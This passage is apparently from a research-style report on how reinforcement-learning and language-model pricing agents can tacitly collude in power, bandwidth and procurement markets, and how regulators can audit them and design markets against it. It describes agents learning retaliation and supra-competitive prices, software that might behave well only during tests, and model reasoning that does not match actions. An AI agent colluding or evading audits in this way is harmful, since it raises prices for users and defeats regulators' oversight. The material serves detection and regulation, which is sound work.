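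Both versions come with a statistical guarantee. The regulator picks a regret level *r*. A seller with regret of at most *r* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one with regret of at least 2*r* fails with the same probability, once the log covers

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × highest price / *r*)² × (1/*m* + 1)² rounds

Here *k* is the number of possible prices and *m* is the probability of the price the seller posts least often. With ten prices up to 1, *m* of 1%, *r* of 0.05 and 95% confidence, *T* is about 6.8 billion rounds, which would take 64,000 years at five minutes a round. The test also adds a margin for error that shrinks as data accumulate, and with less than a quarter of those rounds, every seller would fail because of the margin alone. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.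 A grid operator can avoid the problem by rerunning the market instead of estimating demand.

### How unknown costs weaken the audits

An auditor who does not know a seller's cost has to consider a range of plausible costs, and the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one of them. This can let colluding sellers pass. In the two-seller market, for example, supplying a unit costs nothing, but if the auditor believed it cost 0.25, selling the collusive quantity of 1/4 would look like a best response.

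The 2025 study found the same effect with Q-learners. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in their most profitable competitive equilibrium. Calculated with the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. Calculated with an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret was 0.003, so the seller would have passed. The agent had the correct cost, and its owner had not tried to deceive anyone.

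Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and note that regulators could require software providers to log the costs clients enter. Batteries are harder to audit because the method assumes a fixed cost, while the value of stored energy changes throughout the day.

Sellers whose software optimises badly also fail a regret audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. A failed audit may be enough for a regulator that aims to lower prices, but it does not establish collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes Hartline's more recent argument that some high prices reflect one seller's failure to compete rather than collusion between sellers.

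### Testing the agents

An investigator who has copies of the agents can test how they would respond to situations that do not appear in the market's records. The usual test is to force one agent to compete harder and observe how its rivals react, although a reaction is not necessarily a punishment.

Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market start at 1/4, and the investigator forces one to sell 3/8. A rival interested only in immediate profit would raise its quantity to 5/16, or 0.313. A rival that punished by returning to the Nash quantity would raise it to 0.333. These responses are so close that the investigator would need to repeat the test many times to distinguish them. If both sellers start at the Nash equilibrium instead, the rival's best response to 3/8 is to cut its quantity from 0.333 to 0.313. So in this market, a rival that sells more after the deviation was probably restricting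 its quantity before it.

The direction of a rival's reaction is less informative when sellers set prices, because the best response to a price cut is often another cut. The investigator then has to check whether the rival cuts its price further than its immediate interest justifies, and whether it later raises the price again.

A punishment test alone misses high prices that result from failed learning. For example, it would not flag the agents that Chica and colleagues studied, because agents that never learned what undercutting earns have no reason to punish it. To catch these cases, the investigator can train a replacement for one agent against frozen copies of the others, as Xu and colleagues did. Comparing the replacement's gain with what an agent gains by deviating for one round helps to separate the possible explanations for the high prices.

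| Gain in one round, with rivals' bids fixed | Long-run gain, with rivals free to react | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Market power |
| Yes | None | Collusion sustained by threats |
| Yes | Yes | Failed learning, or threats too weak to deter a good planner |

The replacement must be a good learner, or its failure to find a gain means little. For simple Q-learners, an investigator can calculate the best plan exactly, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. Their agents fit the last row of the table.

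An investigator can also look for punishment without knowing prices or costs. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* describes a method that records how each frozen agent would respond to every possible combination of recent prices. The responses form a map in which each situation leads to the next. Under competition, most situations lead straight back to the usual prices, whereas under collusion many pass through a punishment first, so a single situation becomes a bottleneck on the way back.

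In 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated with the collusion index at 0.67. Bottleneck size is therefore a useful signal, but the study did not establish a cutoff that would work across markets, and a bottleneck can also reflect an operating constraint. The method also misses permanent punishment, because the market never returns to the collusive price. In a small game where the researchers could list every equilibrium, 28 looked competitive, but 27 of those contained a collusive price protected by permanent punishment.

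Four generators with 12 possible bids each have 20,736 combinations of past bids to check if their bids depend only on the previous round, and about 430 million if they depend on the previous two. Agents that keep learning or choose bids at random need a different method.

An owner might also hand over software that behaves well only during tests. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning. Testing the agents in the live market would avoid this, but each forced deviation would change what real companies earn and what users pay, and the agents would learn from it.

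### Reading code, training logs and stated reasons

An agent's code can show what its developer trained it to maximise. A reward that includes the profits of rival owners is strong evidence that the software does not serve each client independently. A reward based only on the owner's profit is weak evidence against collusion, since agents in many simulations learned to charge high prices with such rewards.

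The code also shows what information an agent uses, and therefore whether it could retaliate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information the agents use.

Training logs can help separate threats from failed learning. Suppose a Q-learner's estimate for restraint is slightly higher than its estimate for deviating. If the agent tried deviating thousands of times and its profit fell after rivals reacted, the estimate for deviating reflects a threat. If it tried only a few times, early in training, that estimate is probably out of date. A neural network has no table of estimates to read, so the log of what it tried and earned matters more than the code. Logs may also show that the owner trained many agents and kept the most profitable one. Selecting agents this way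 can favour collusive ones even if none of them was rewarded for colluding.

Language models' written reasoning is easier to read but less reliable. Fish and colleagues found that it can affect prices, but some models that Tran and Yu tested mentioned retaliation without ever retaliating. An investigator should therefore compare agents' messages with their actions and regret, as Nakamura and colleagues did.

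Bichler and colleagues warn that checking a language model and its instructions is not enough, because the rest of the agent's set-up also affects prices. An audit should therefore record how often the agent sets prices and what price history it sees.

### False alarms and missed cases

Shared forecasts can make innocent sellers appear to be withholding supply together. If ten battery owners save energy at 6 pm because the same forecast wrongly predicts a higher price at 7 pm, each will seem in hindsight to have turned down a profitable sale. An investigator should judge each bid against the forecast its owner had at the time. That may clear the owners, but a forecast that repeatedly errs in ways that encourage saving energy still deserves attention.

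Checks based on cost are unreliable when the network has bottlenecks. If the generator in the congested city has a cost of €40 and offers its power at €400, its markup is 900%, but its deviation gain is zero if a lower offer would not sell any more power. Congestion does not rule out collusion, though, since market power and signs of punishment appeared together in two of the markets that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested. Letting each generator switch to its best response in turn roughly shows how much of the price comes from market power alone, though a congested market may have several equilibria.

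If an investigator sets the value of stored energy too low, a battery that is sensibly saving energy will appear to be withholding it. Setting the value too high makes real withholding look sensible, and collusion can itself cause this error. Suppose a battery can sell at A$150 at 6 pm or wait until 7 pm, when the price will be A$160 because other batteries are also withholding energy. With competition, the 7 pm price would be A$120. Waiting is the most profitable choice at the prices the battery faces, so the test shows no lost profit. An estimate built from past prices, such as Eschenbaum's, could miss long-running withholding for this reason.

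Agents that are still learning can also be mistaken for colluding ones. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents that learned only from their own results, the typical market took 600,000 rounds to become competitive, or nearly six years at five minutes per round. Markets in which both agents could work out what every other price would have earned took fewer than 10,000 rounds, or about five weeks.

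Prices can stabilize before agents have finished learning. Schlechtinger and colleagues counted a run as settled once the average price had barely moved for more than 100 episodes and remained stable afterward. Agents that never tried undercutting would pass this check. Measuring the deviation gain several times is more informative, because the gain should shrink if agents are still learning to compete. An early audit can also miss collusion that takes longer to develop.

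### A sequence of checks for an operator

A grid operator can begin with its own records and ask for more access only where the results justify it:

1. Select intervals with prices well above cost, and note which transmission lines were full and which sellers may share software.
2. Rerun each interval with one seller's offers lowered, valuing stored energy with the forecasts available at the time. If no change would have paid the seller, market power is the likelier explanation.
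3. Where a change would have paid, calculate the extra cost per megawatt-hour that would justify the original bid. Ask the owner for dated records of such a cost.
4. Repeat the measurement over several months to see whether the gain shrinks as the agents learn.
5. If the gain persists, test whether the restraint protects clients of the same software provider more than it protects similar groups of other sellers.
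6. Obtain frozen copies of the agents and feed them past market data. If a copy does not reproduce the bids on record, it may not be the software that the owner uses.
7. Force deviations in a simulator and train a replacement for each suspected agent. Use the training logs to check whether the agents ever learned what competing would earn.

Most of these checks also suit an operator that auctions bandwidth or computing time, since it can rerun its own auctions. The main difficulty is finding out what the capacity is worth to each buyer, because buyers have a reason to understate it. A regulator of wireless service cannot rerun customers' choices, so it would need either to have sellers log their price probabilities for a regret audit or to start with copies of the agents.

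## Which learning rules avoid collusion?

In the standard pricing market, agents cannot keep colluding if they all eventually abandon prices that have almost always earned less than some alternative. Many common learning algorithms do this. But the guarantee covers only agents that pursue immediate profit alone, so it doesn't cover batteries, which have to pass up sales now to make better ones later. Simpler precautions, such as ignoring rivals' prices or switching to neural networks, have lowered prices in some simulations but not in others.

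### Low regret is not enough

An agent's external regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round. Many learning algorithms guarantee that this regret, averaged over rounds, shrinks towards zero. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran two of these algorithms for a million rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, and both settled at the Nash price. They also proved that low external regret does not guarantee convergence to the Nash price.

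The proof uses two identical sellers with no costs. Every customer buys from one of them, though not always from the cheaper one. The Nash price is 2, at which each seller earns 1. If both charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other, each averages 2.73. Neither could earn as much by keeping to one price while the rival follows this pattern. A price near 3 would earn far less in the rounds when the rival charges 30, and a price just below 30 would attract almost nobody in the other rounds. The best single price, about 26.75, would average only 2.34. So neither seller has any external regret, and similar patterns can keep prices above any given level.

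Internal regret, also called swap regret, is calculated separately for each action. It is the same measure as the calibrated regret in the audits described earlier. In the example, if a seller charged 26.75 whenever it now charges 30, it would earn 25.75 in those rounds instead of 15, so its internal regret is large.

The example requires both sellers to switch to 30 in the same rounds. Some algorithm with low external regret would do this, but the proof gives no reason to expect that the common ones would.

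### Abandoning what almost always does worse

Nisan and Zerah looked for the weakest requirement on an agent that would rule out such patterns. One action is δ-dominated by another if, against the rivals' actual choices so far, it would have earned at least as much as the other in no more than a small share δ of rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerance ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that the agent uses δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds over a long enough run. This must hold whatever the rivals do.

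When every agent in a market has this property, their choices narrow step by step. In the two-seller market, for example, suppose each seller chooses from a finely spaced list of quantities up to 1/2. A seller's best response to a rival that sells *r* is still (1 − *r*)/2.

1. The rival sells at most 1/2, so the best response is at least 1/4. Any smaller quantity always earns less than 1/4 would, and both agents abandon it.
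2. Both now sell at least 1/4, so the best response is at most 3/8. The agents abandon larger quantities.
3. Both now sell at most 3/8, so the best response is at least 5/16. The agents abandon the collusive quantity of 1/4.

Further steps narrow the range towards the Nash quantity of 1/3. The agents do not need to reason this way, because each one only drops options that keep doing worse, which makes other options do worse for its rival.

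The proof for sellers that set prices eliminates prices from both ends of the list. If the highest price is well above the Nash level and the rival never charges more than that, the next price down always earns more. Once both agents have dropped the highest price, the same argument applies to the next one. Similar reasoning eliminates very low prices, starting with the lowest. The remaining prices are within two steps of the Nash price.

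This guarantee sets no time limit, so users could pay high prices for an unknown period first. It also does little to predict the outcome in markets where several outcomes survive the elimination. In Zai and Berry's shared band with widely spaced prices, for example, both sellers charging 0.05 and both charging 0.15 were Nash equilibria, so domination avoidance rules out neither. Domination avoidance also does not reduce market power. A generator that the operator cannot replace would keep making its highest offer, because no other offer earns more.

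The guarantee also requires every seller to use such a rule, just as a regret audit has to cover every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that even if one seller's algorithm guarantees low internal regret, its rival can keep prices above the competitive level with a pricing strategy that never reacts to that seller. Both sellers profit, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

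### Which algorithms qualify

| Learning rule | How the agent chooses | Domination-avoiding? |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Takes the best response to the mix of actions its rivals have used so far | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights | Picks at random, strongly favouring actions with high total past rewards | Yes |
| Follow the perturbed leader | Adds random noise to each action's past total and picks the highest | Yes |
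| Exp3 | Works like multiplicative weights, but learns only from the rewards it received | Yes |
| Internal-regret minimisers | Adjust until swapping one action for another would not have helped | Yes |
| Q-learning with memory | Picks the action with the highest immediate profit plus expected future profit | No |

Some of these rules require the length of the run to be known in advance. They qualify if the agent restarts its learning at intervals that double each time.

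An agent can remember last round's prices and still be domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of a qualifying rule for each combination of those prices. Q-learning is not domination-avoiding because it counts future profit, so it can keep charging a price that looks worse in every round. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the marshmallow test, in which children get a second treat if they wait before eating the first. Domination-avoiding agents cannot give up profit now to earn more later, and the researchers regard this as the main limit of their result, since cleverer agents can.

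Removing foresight is not enough either. Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless Q-learners were not domination-avoiding, because out-of-date estimates led them to keep choosing an action that always gave a lower reward. An agent therefore needs good information about the actions it did not take, as well as a short horizon.

### Is it enough to ignore rivals?

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that ignoring rivals' prices is not enough to prevent collusion, even though an agent that ignores them cannot deliberately punish a price cut. Their sellers estimate how sales depend on price, work out the most profitable price, and add a small random change so that they keep learning. An oblivious seller uses only its own prices in the estimate, while an informed seller also uses its rivals' prices.

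In one of their simulated markets, each seller's demand, apart from random noise, is

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The Nash price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. If the two sellers' prices move independently, an oblivious seller correctly finds that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit. If the prices rise and fall together, the reduction appears to be only 0.6 units, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. A seller that believes this will charge 2.5/(2 × 0.6), which is the collusive price of 2.08, without looking ahead or threatening its rival.

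The outcome depends on how much the sellers experiment. When they experimented less over time, average prices could settle at many levels. If both sellers cut back at the same pace, most simulated runs ended above the Nash price. If one experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price. When both kept experimenting at a constant rate, prices converged to the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi prove this convergence only for strong experimentation, but it also occurred in simulations with far less experimentation than their proof requires.

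Constant experimentation costs a seller some revenue, but the loss can be small. In the example, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cost about 0.01 a round, compared with revenue of 2.44 at the Nash price.

If Australian batteries running the same software hold back because each overestimates its own effect on the price, varying their bids independently would help correct the error.

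Informed sellers reached the Nash price without needing to experiment indefinitely. But they were also short-sighted, because they responded to forecasts based on rivals' average past prices and did not consider how rivals would react. The result therefore does not show that patient agents can observe one another's prices without colluding.

### Less memory and less patience

Shortening an agent's memory has inconsistent effects. When agents had no memory, prices fell to the lowest available level in Zai and Berry's shared band, but bids did not reliably fall in the four-generator electricity market.

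Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length and content of Q-learners' memory. Agents that remembered only their own prices ended near the Nash price with a memory of one or two rounds, and charged more with a longer memory. Agents that also remembered their rival's prices charged more, but a longer memory lowered their prices. One likely reason is that the Q-table became too large to fill. With 15 prices and two sellers, a three-round memory creates 11.4 million states, and the agents trained for only a million rounds.

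Lowering the discount factor works more predictably. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this with language models by stating a discount factor in their instructions. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 charged an average of $1.80, 22% above the Nash price of $1.47, while two with a factor of 0 charged the Nash price. When a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, prices averaged $1.62, so changing one agent removed just over half of the increase.

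### Neural networks instead of tables

Deng and colleagues also compared tabular Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks, DQN and PPO. They placed two identical agents in each of three markets and ran each combination 20 times. The table shows the approximate collusion index.

| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but not identical products | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
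| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

PPO appears to avoid collusion except when the sellers have limited capacity. In the limited-capacity market, neither seller could serve more than 60% of the customers who would buy at a price of zero. This market, shown in the last row, is the most relevant to infrastructure because generators, batteries and networks all have capacity limits, although real limits are more complicated.

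The researchers suggest that DQN competes more because it learns from a random sample of past rounds, which makes it harder to settle into a high-price routine. They attribute PPO's low prices partly to its small, steady adjustments. They did not test either explanation separately. Both methods were designed to pursue future profit, so they could in principle learn to collude, and the TD3 agents in the four-generator market did learn to punish a rival. A method that lowers prices now may stop doing so when someone improves its training.

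### Mixing algorithms

Markets that mix different algorithms are not always competitive, even though different algorithms can have trouble coordinating. When Deng and colleagues matched a trained Q-learner with a new DQN or PPO agent, the new agent learned to charge about 1.6 while the Q-learner stayed near 1.8, both above the Nash price of 1.47. The new agent earned more than it would have under full collusion, and the Q-learner earned roughly the Nash profit. The researchers had stopped training the Q-learner, so it could not adapt in response to its lower profit.

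Language models and Q-learners also failed to settle on a shared high price in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. After 1,000 rounds, prices were 2% above the Nash level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if learning continued. These figures use the cheaper seller's price, so the average customer may have paid more. When only one of two language models could see its rival's past prices, the increase over the Nash level fell from 22% to 7%.

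The same experiments suggest that adding sellers reduces collusion, though by less than the reported figures imply. Prices were 36% above the benchmark with three patient language models, 11% with four and 3% with five, but the benchmark was always the Nash price for two sellers. If demand otherwise stayed the same, the Nash price for five sellers would be about $1.31, and their final price of $1.51 would be about 15% above it.

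An operator has little control over the mix in any case. Owners choose their own software, and many may choose the same successful product.

### Could a battery follow such a rule?

Suppose a battery is full at 5 pm, when power sells for A$100 per megawatt-hour, and its owner expects a price of A$200 at 7 pm. An agent that judged each interval only by its immediate profit would sell at 5 pm, because waiting earns nothing in that interval. It would also never recharge at a positive price, because buying power costs money and brings no reward until later. A ban on all foresight would therefore stop the battery from saving power for times when prices are higher.

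It might be possible to keep foresight about stored energy and remove foresight about rivals' reactions. Nobody appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone. The software could score each possible bid as

profit in this interval + forecast value of the energy left

The forecast could use the weather, expected demand and rivals' usual offers, but not how rivals would respond to the battery's own bid. Suppose selling 5 MWh more at 6 pm would bring in A$500, and keeping that energy for later is worth A$400, so the sale gains A$100. If rivals would retaliate tomorrow and cost the battery A$300, an agent with full foresight would keep the energy, but an agent using this score would sell it.

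In practice, it is harder to separate predicting the ordinary effects of storage from predicting retaliation. If one battery sells more at 6 pm, others may sell less and have more energy left for 7 pm, which lowers the later price. A good forecast should include this effect. But software that can predict how its own bids change rivals' later offers can also learn to predict retaliation. A rule would have to allow the first kind of prediction and forbid the second, and a neural network does not store the two separately.

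A forecast based on past prices could also reflect any restraint that rivals already practise. Audits of stored energy have the same weakness.

The proof by Nisan and Zerah assumes that the same game repeats, so it does not cover this design, in which stored energy links one interval to the next. One way to meet that assumption would be to treat a full day's plan as a single action and the day's profit as its reward, with the battery ending each day at the same charge. But the agent would get only one result a day, so 100,000 rounds of learning would take 274 years unless it could calculate what other plans would have earned. If the plans could respond to rivals' bids during the day, agents would also have 288 intervals a day in which to retaliate.

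In Abada and Lambin's battery simulations, a regulator could achieve socially desirable outcomes by requiring agents to learn separately or by intervening while they learned. This is some evidence that agents in storage markets do not have to give up foresight altogether to avoid collusion.

The objection is weaker for other infrastructure. An agent that buys bandwidth for immediate use has little to carry over from one round to the next, so it would lose much less by following a short-sighted rule.

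### Why would an owner adopt a rule that earns less?

The prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* allow a rough estimate of how much profit an owner would lose by making its agent short-sighted. The table shows the owner's profit as a multiple of the Nash profit. The estimate assumes the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues, which gives the same Nash and monopoly prices as the paper. The figures for agents that differ from each other come from one typical run.

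| Owner's agent | Rival is patient | Rival is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Short-sighted | 1.34 | 1.00 |

An owner earns more with a patient agent, whichever type of agent the rival uses, so owners seem unlikely to adopt less patient agents voluntarily. If both owners choose patient agents, users pay the highest price.

Slow learning is another drawback of safer algorithms. Bichler and colleagues paired one type of language-model agent with each of four standard learners, including Exp3 and an internal-regret minimiser. Over 2,000 rounds, the language model earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit in each pairing, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. At five minutes a round, 2,000 rounds take about a week, but few owners would wait years for a safer algorithm to catch up.

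Better information can remove that disadvantage. A learner that could calculate what every price would have earned took 71% of the profit from another type of language-model agent by pricing one or two steps below it. Competing hard can therefore be profitable when the rival is slow to respond, as it also was for the deep learners that faced a fixed Q-learner.

Wu and Zeevi reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, every seller does best by taking rivals' prices into account, and the market then becomes competitive. But their sellers could choose only between two short-sighted methods. The result gives owners a reason to prefer software that uses rivals' prices over software that ignores them, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer a patient agent to either.

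### Could anyone check compliance?

An operator that can rerun its market could look for clear violations of domination avoidance. Suppose the reruns show that a generator's offer of A$150 did at least as well as an offer of A$140 in only 2% of last month's intervals. A domination-avoiding agent with enough experience should have nearly stopped offering A$150. But the formal property covers all possible rivals and has no time limit, so no finite record can prove that an agent has it. A regulator would have to choose a cut-off and decide how long an agent may take to learn.

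Low internal regret is a more practical standard, because the regret audits already measure it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that each seller can meet this standard without relying on the others. Nisan and Zerah prove that any algorithm guaranteed to have low internal regret is also domination-avoiding, so one audit could check for both properties, though it may need a very long record.

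Either check must use the profit of the agent's own owner, because an agent trained on the combined profit of several owners could avoid every action that looks bad under its reward and still collude.

Software is easiest to inspect for foresight when its discount factor is an explicit setting. A language model has no such setting beyond its instructions, but its inputs make a difference. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents full price histories that included the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' written notes discussed the rival. When the agents got summarised histories without the rival's prices, only 3% to 6% did. Such notes are an imperfect guide to behaviour.

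A rule that banned agents from learning anything useful about one another would exclude some of the algorithms that compete best. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study agents whose internal regret shrinks to zero and prove that, against a broad class of learning opponents, there are games in which the history of play always contains information that an agent can profit from. The ban need not exclude good algorithms in every market, since at a Nash equilibrium a single fixed strategy earns as much as any use of that information. But the result is a good reason to regulate how agents use what they learn about rivals rather than whether they learn it.

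## Which market designs and rules make collusion harder?

A market operator sets the rules under which participants' software learns, though it rarely chooses the software. It can make undercutting more profitable or retaliation slower, and it can limit how high prices go if sellers collude anyway. Most of these changes have drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on learning agents.

### One clearing price or pay-as-bid

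Most power markets pay every accepted seller the same clearing price. Pay-as-bid markets instead pay each accepted seller the price it offered. AEMC argues that a single price reduces the risk of collusion. A generator that offers power at cost still receives the higher clearing price, so it has little need to know what others will offer. Under pay-as-bid, it has to guess the highest offer the operator will accept, which gives sellers a stronger reason to coordinate.

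Some theory also supports the opposite view. Eschenbaum cites 2003 work by Natalia Fabra that found repeated single-price auctions can make tacit collusion easier because sellers gain less by deviating.

An invented example shows why. Two generators can each supply 100 MW at no cost, demand is 100 MW, and the price cap is €100 per megawatt-hour. Each offers 49 MW at €0 and the rest at €100. The operator needs 2 MW of the €100 power, so everyone receives €100 and each generator earns €5,000 an hour. If one of them cuts its upper offer to €99, it sells 51 MW at €99 and earns €5,049. It can't take any more of its rival's sales, because the rival offers its other 49 MW at €0.

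Under pay-as-bid, those cheap offers would earn nothing. Both generators would have to offer their power at €100 to make €5,000 each, but either could then earn €9,900 by offering all of its power at €99 and selling 100 MW.

| Payment rule | Each earns by colluding | Best deviation earns | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | €5,000 | €5,049 | 0.01 |
| Pay-as-bid | €5,000 | €9,900 | 0.49 |

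The last column assumes that a deviation leads to permanent competition at a price of zero. With a single price, even very impatient agents could sustain this arrangement. It would also be hard to detect, since a test for missed profit would show a gain of only 1%. The shape of the offers is weak evidence of collusion because competitive generators in Australia also offer some power near the price floor and some near the cap, according to AEMC.

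Learning agents may not find such an arrangement. When Banchio and Skrzypacz auctioned single items to Q-learners, bids stayed competitive if the winner paid the second-highest bid, but fell if the winner paid its own bid. This result may not apply to power plants, because a bidder for a single item has no separate cheap units to protect a collusive price.

Pay-as-bid can also waste fuel. Suppose a plant with a cost of €10 per megawatt-hour bids €45 because it expects the operator to accept that price, while a plant with a cost of €30 bids €40. The operator buys from the second plant, and each megawatt-hour costs €20 more to produce than it would have at the first. Given this waste and the conflicting evidence, fear of collusion is a poor reason to abandon a single clearing price.

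### Learning sellers in procurement auctions

In a reverse auction, sellers bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. In the Naval Postgraduate School study *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) simulated the kind of auction the US military uses to buy routine goods and services. In the accompanying slides, Tai asks whether the government will hold more small, frequent auctions, and lists computing power for AI among the things it might buy.

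In Tai's experiment, two Q-learners with no costs chose among seven bids, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, and remembered both bids from the previous auction. The competitive benchmark was a one-shot Nash equilibrium in which both bid 1/6. After 100,000 auctions, the learners bid about 0.6 on average across 100 runs. In the run Tai describes in detail, one agent had learned to drop its bid from 2/3 to 1/6 if its rival undercut it with a bid of 1/2. Tai says this suggests punishment, but did not force a deviation to test it.

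The increase looks larger because the benchmark is the lower of two Nash equilibria. Both agents bidding 1/3 is also an equilibrium, because a seller earns 1/6 whether it shares the contract at that price or undercuts to win all of it. The learned bids were 3.6 times the lower equilibrium bid but 1.8 times the higher one.

Incomplete learning may explain part of the rest. Tai estimates that each agent tried every entry in its table about 408 times at random, but 408 is the average for each of the 49 situations an agent could face. Each situation has seven possible bids, so the average per entry is closer to 58.

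Adding a third seller cut the average bid to about 1/3, which suggests that buyers can gain a lot by attracting more bidders. That bid is still above the competitive level, because each of the three sellers earns 1/9 by sharing the contract at 1/3 but could earn 1/6 by undercutting the others.

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024) tested other agents under a similar rule in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*. Each bidder chose either a fair price or a higher, collusive one, and bidders that chose the high price earned nothing if anyone else chose the fair one. The table gives the percentage of auctions in which all the bidders made the same choice. In the remaining auctions, at least one bidder chose the fair price, so the buyer avoided the collusive price.

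| Learning rule | Two equal bidders: all fair | Two equal bidders: all collusive | Five unequal bidders: all fair | Five unequal bidders: all collusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 | 4 | 32 | 1 |
| Mostly best-looking action | 70 | 3 | 35 | 1 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 52 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| DQN variant | 37 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| UCB | 40 | 58 | 22 | 8 |

Thompson sampling is a bandit method that chooses each action at random, with probability equal to its chance of being the best. UCB was the only rule that often led to collusion. It makes no random choices, so identical bidders moved together, as Douglas and colleagues found with other deterministic learners. With five equal bidders, UCB still reached the collusive outcome 43% of the time. The rate fell to 8% only when there were more bidders and they were also unequal in strength.

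The DQN agents hardly coordinated. If two bidders each independently chose the high price 40% of the time, both would choose it in 16% of auctions, which is exactly the result in the table. With five such bidders, all five would choose it in 1% of auctions. A lowest-bid rule can therefore protect a buyer even from agents that have not learned to compete, if enough of them bid.

The agents' limited information about past play probably explains much of the difference from Tai's result. Three of the five rules in the minimum-price game ignored past play. The other two used average behaviour since the start of the run, which a single recent undercut barely changes. Tai's agents saw their rival's exact last bid.

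### Limits on bids

A price cap limits the harm from collusion but may not make collusion less stable. In the two-seller market, the collusive price is 1/2 and users gain 0.125. With a cap of 0.4, the sellers maximize their joint profit by selling 0.3 each, and users gain 0.18. However, a seller then gains very little by deviating, so the sellers need a discount factor of only 0.22, compared with 0.53 for full collusion. AEMC, by contrast, expects a cap to make collusion harder to sustain because it reduces the reward.

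A cap can also give sellers a price to aim for. AEMC cites a study of American credit-card companies, whose interest rates tended to move towards legal ceilings that were too high to bind in a competitive market. Some of the language-model sellers described earlier set their first prices near the ceiling given in their instructions. A low cap also reduces the money available for new power plants in a market like Australia's, where occasional high prices help to pay for them.

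Some operators also limit individual offers. If a gas plant seems to have market power, the operator can compare its offer with the price of fuel and replace the offer if it is too high. Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* that this works badly for batteries because nobody publishes what their stored energy could earn later.

Their simulation divided 48 identical batteries, with a combined power of 2.4 GW, among between one and 48 owners. As ownership became more concentrated, the batteries charged and discharged more slowly, and both their revenue and the system's fuel costs rose. Each battery's strategy responded only to market conditions and its own stored energy, which left no way to punish rivals, so the increase in revenue came from market power.

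Brock and colleagues point to a method by Qi and Xu (2025) for setting price limits on stored energy by location. Location matters because a full transmission line can make stored energy worth more on one side than on the other. Suppose battery operators in a congested city can expect €160 later in the evening, while operators elsewhere can expect €120. A single limit of €160 would let operators outside the city ask €40 too much. A limit of €120 would push operators in the city to sell early, leaving less energy for the hours when the city needs it most.

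An operator would have to forecast those later prices, and if it relied on past prices, it might build the effects of earlier withholding into the limit. A price limit also would not stop a battery from withholding quantity. The batteries in the simulation submitted only the amount they would charge or discharge, so there was no offer price to limit. An operator that limits offers would also need to require batteries to offer their available power, except for energy they have good reason to save.

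### More transmission, more sellers and responsive demand

In the earlier example of the congested city, a full line let a local generator push the price to €400. If the line could carry all 100 MW that the city needs, the price would fall to €20 and users would save €38,000 an hour. If such hours were common, the savings alone would justify the new capacity, but lines take years to plan and build.

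A larger line also brings more sellers into the same market, which makes collusion harder to sustain. AEMC considers policies that promote competition the most effective protection. It argues that lower barriers to entry make collusion harder and less profitable. It recommends keeping planning rules and connection costs to the minimum needed, and investing in lines between regions where this lowers prices. It also expects batteries to relieve some congestion, although a battery in a congested area can gain market power if few others operate there.

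AEMC also wants users to be able to respond to prices, for example by letting household batteries and pool pumps take part in the wholesale market. When users buy less at high prices, sellers earn less by colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues' model implies that such a response would reduce the harm from collusion without making collusion less stable.

### What to publish, and when

Publishing rivals' bids late gives a seller more time to profit from undercutting before the others respond. In the simple pricing model, a seller that undercuts its only rival takes the whole market until the rival finds out. If this takes *k* rounds, collusion is stable only when

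δ^*k* ≥ 1/2

The table shows how long the delay must be to break this condition in a market with five-minute rounds.

| Discount factor | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 minutes |
| 0.99 | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| 0.999 | 2.4 days |
| 0.9999995 | About 13 years |

A one-day delay would therefore stop short-sighted agents from relying on retaliation, but it would not restrain an agent as patient as its owner. In practice, delays would work less well than these figures suggest, because the clearing price is public immediately. If it drops unexpectedly, sellers can suspect that someone has undercut them, even if they don't know who.

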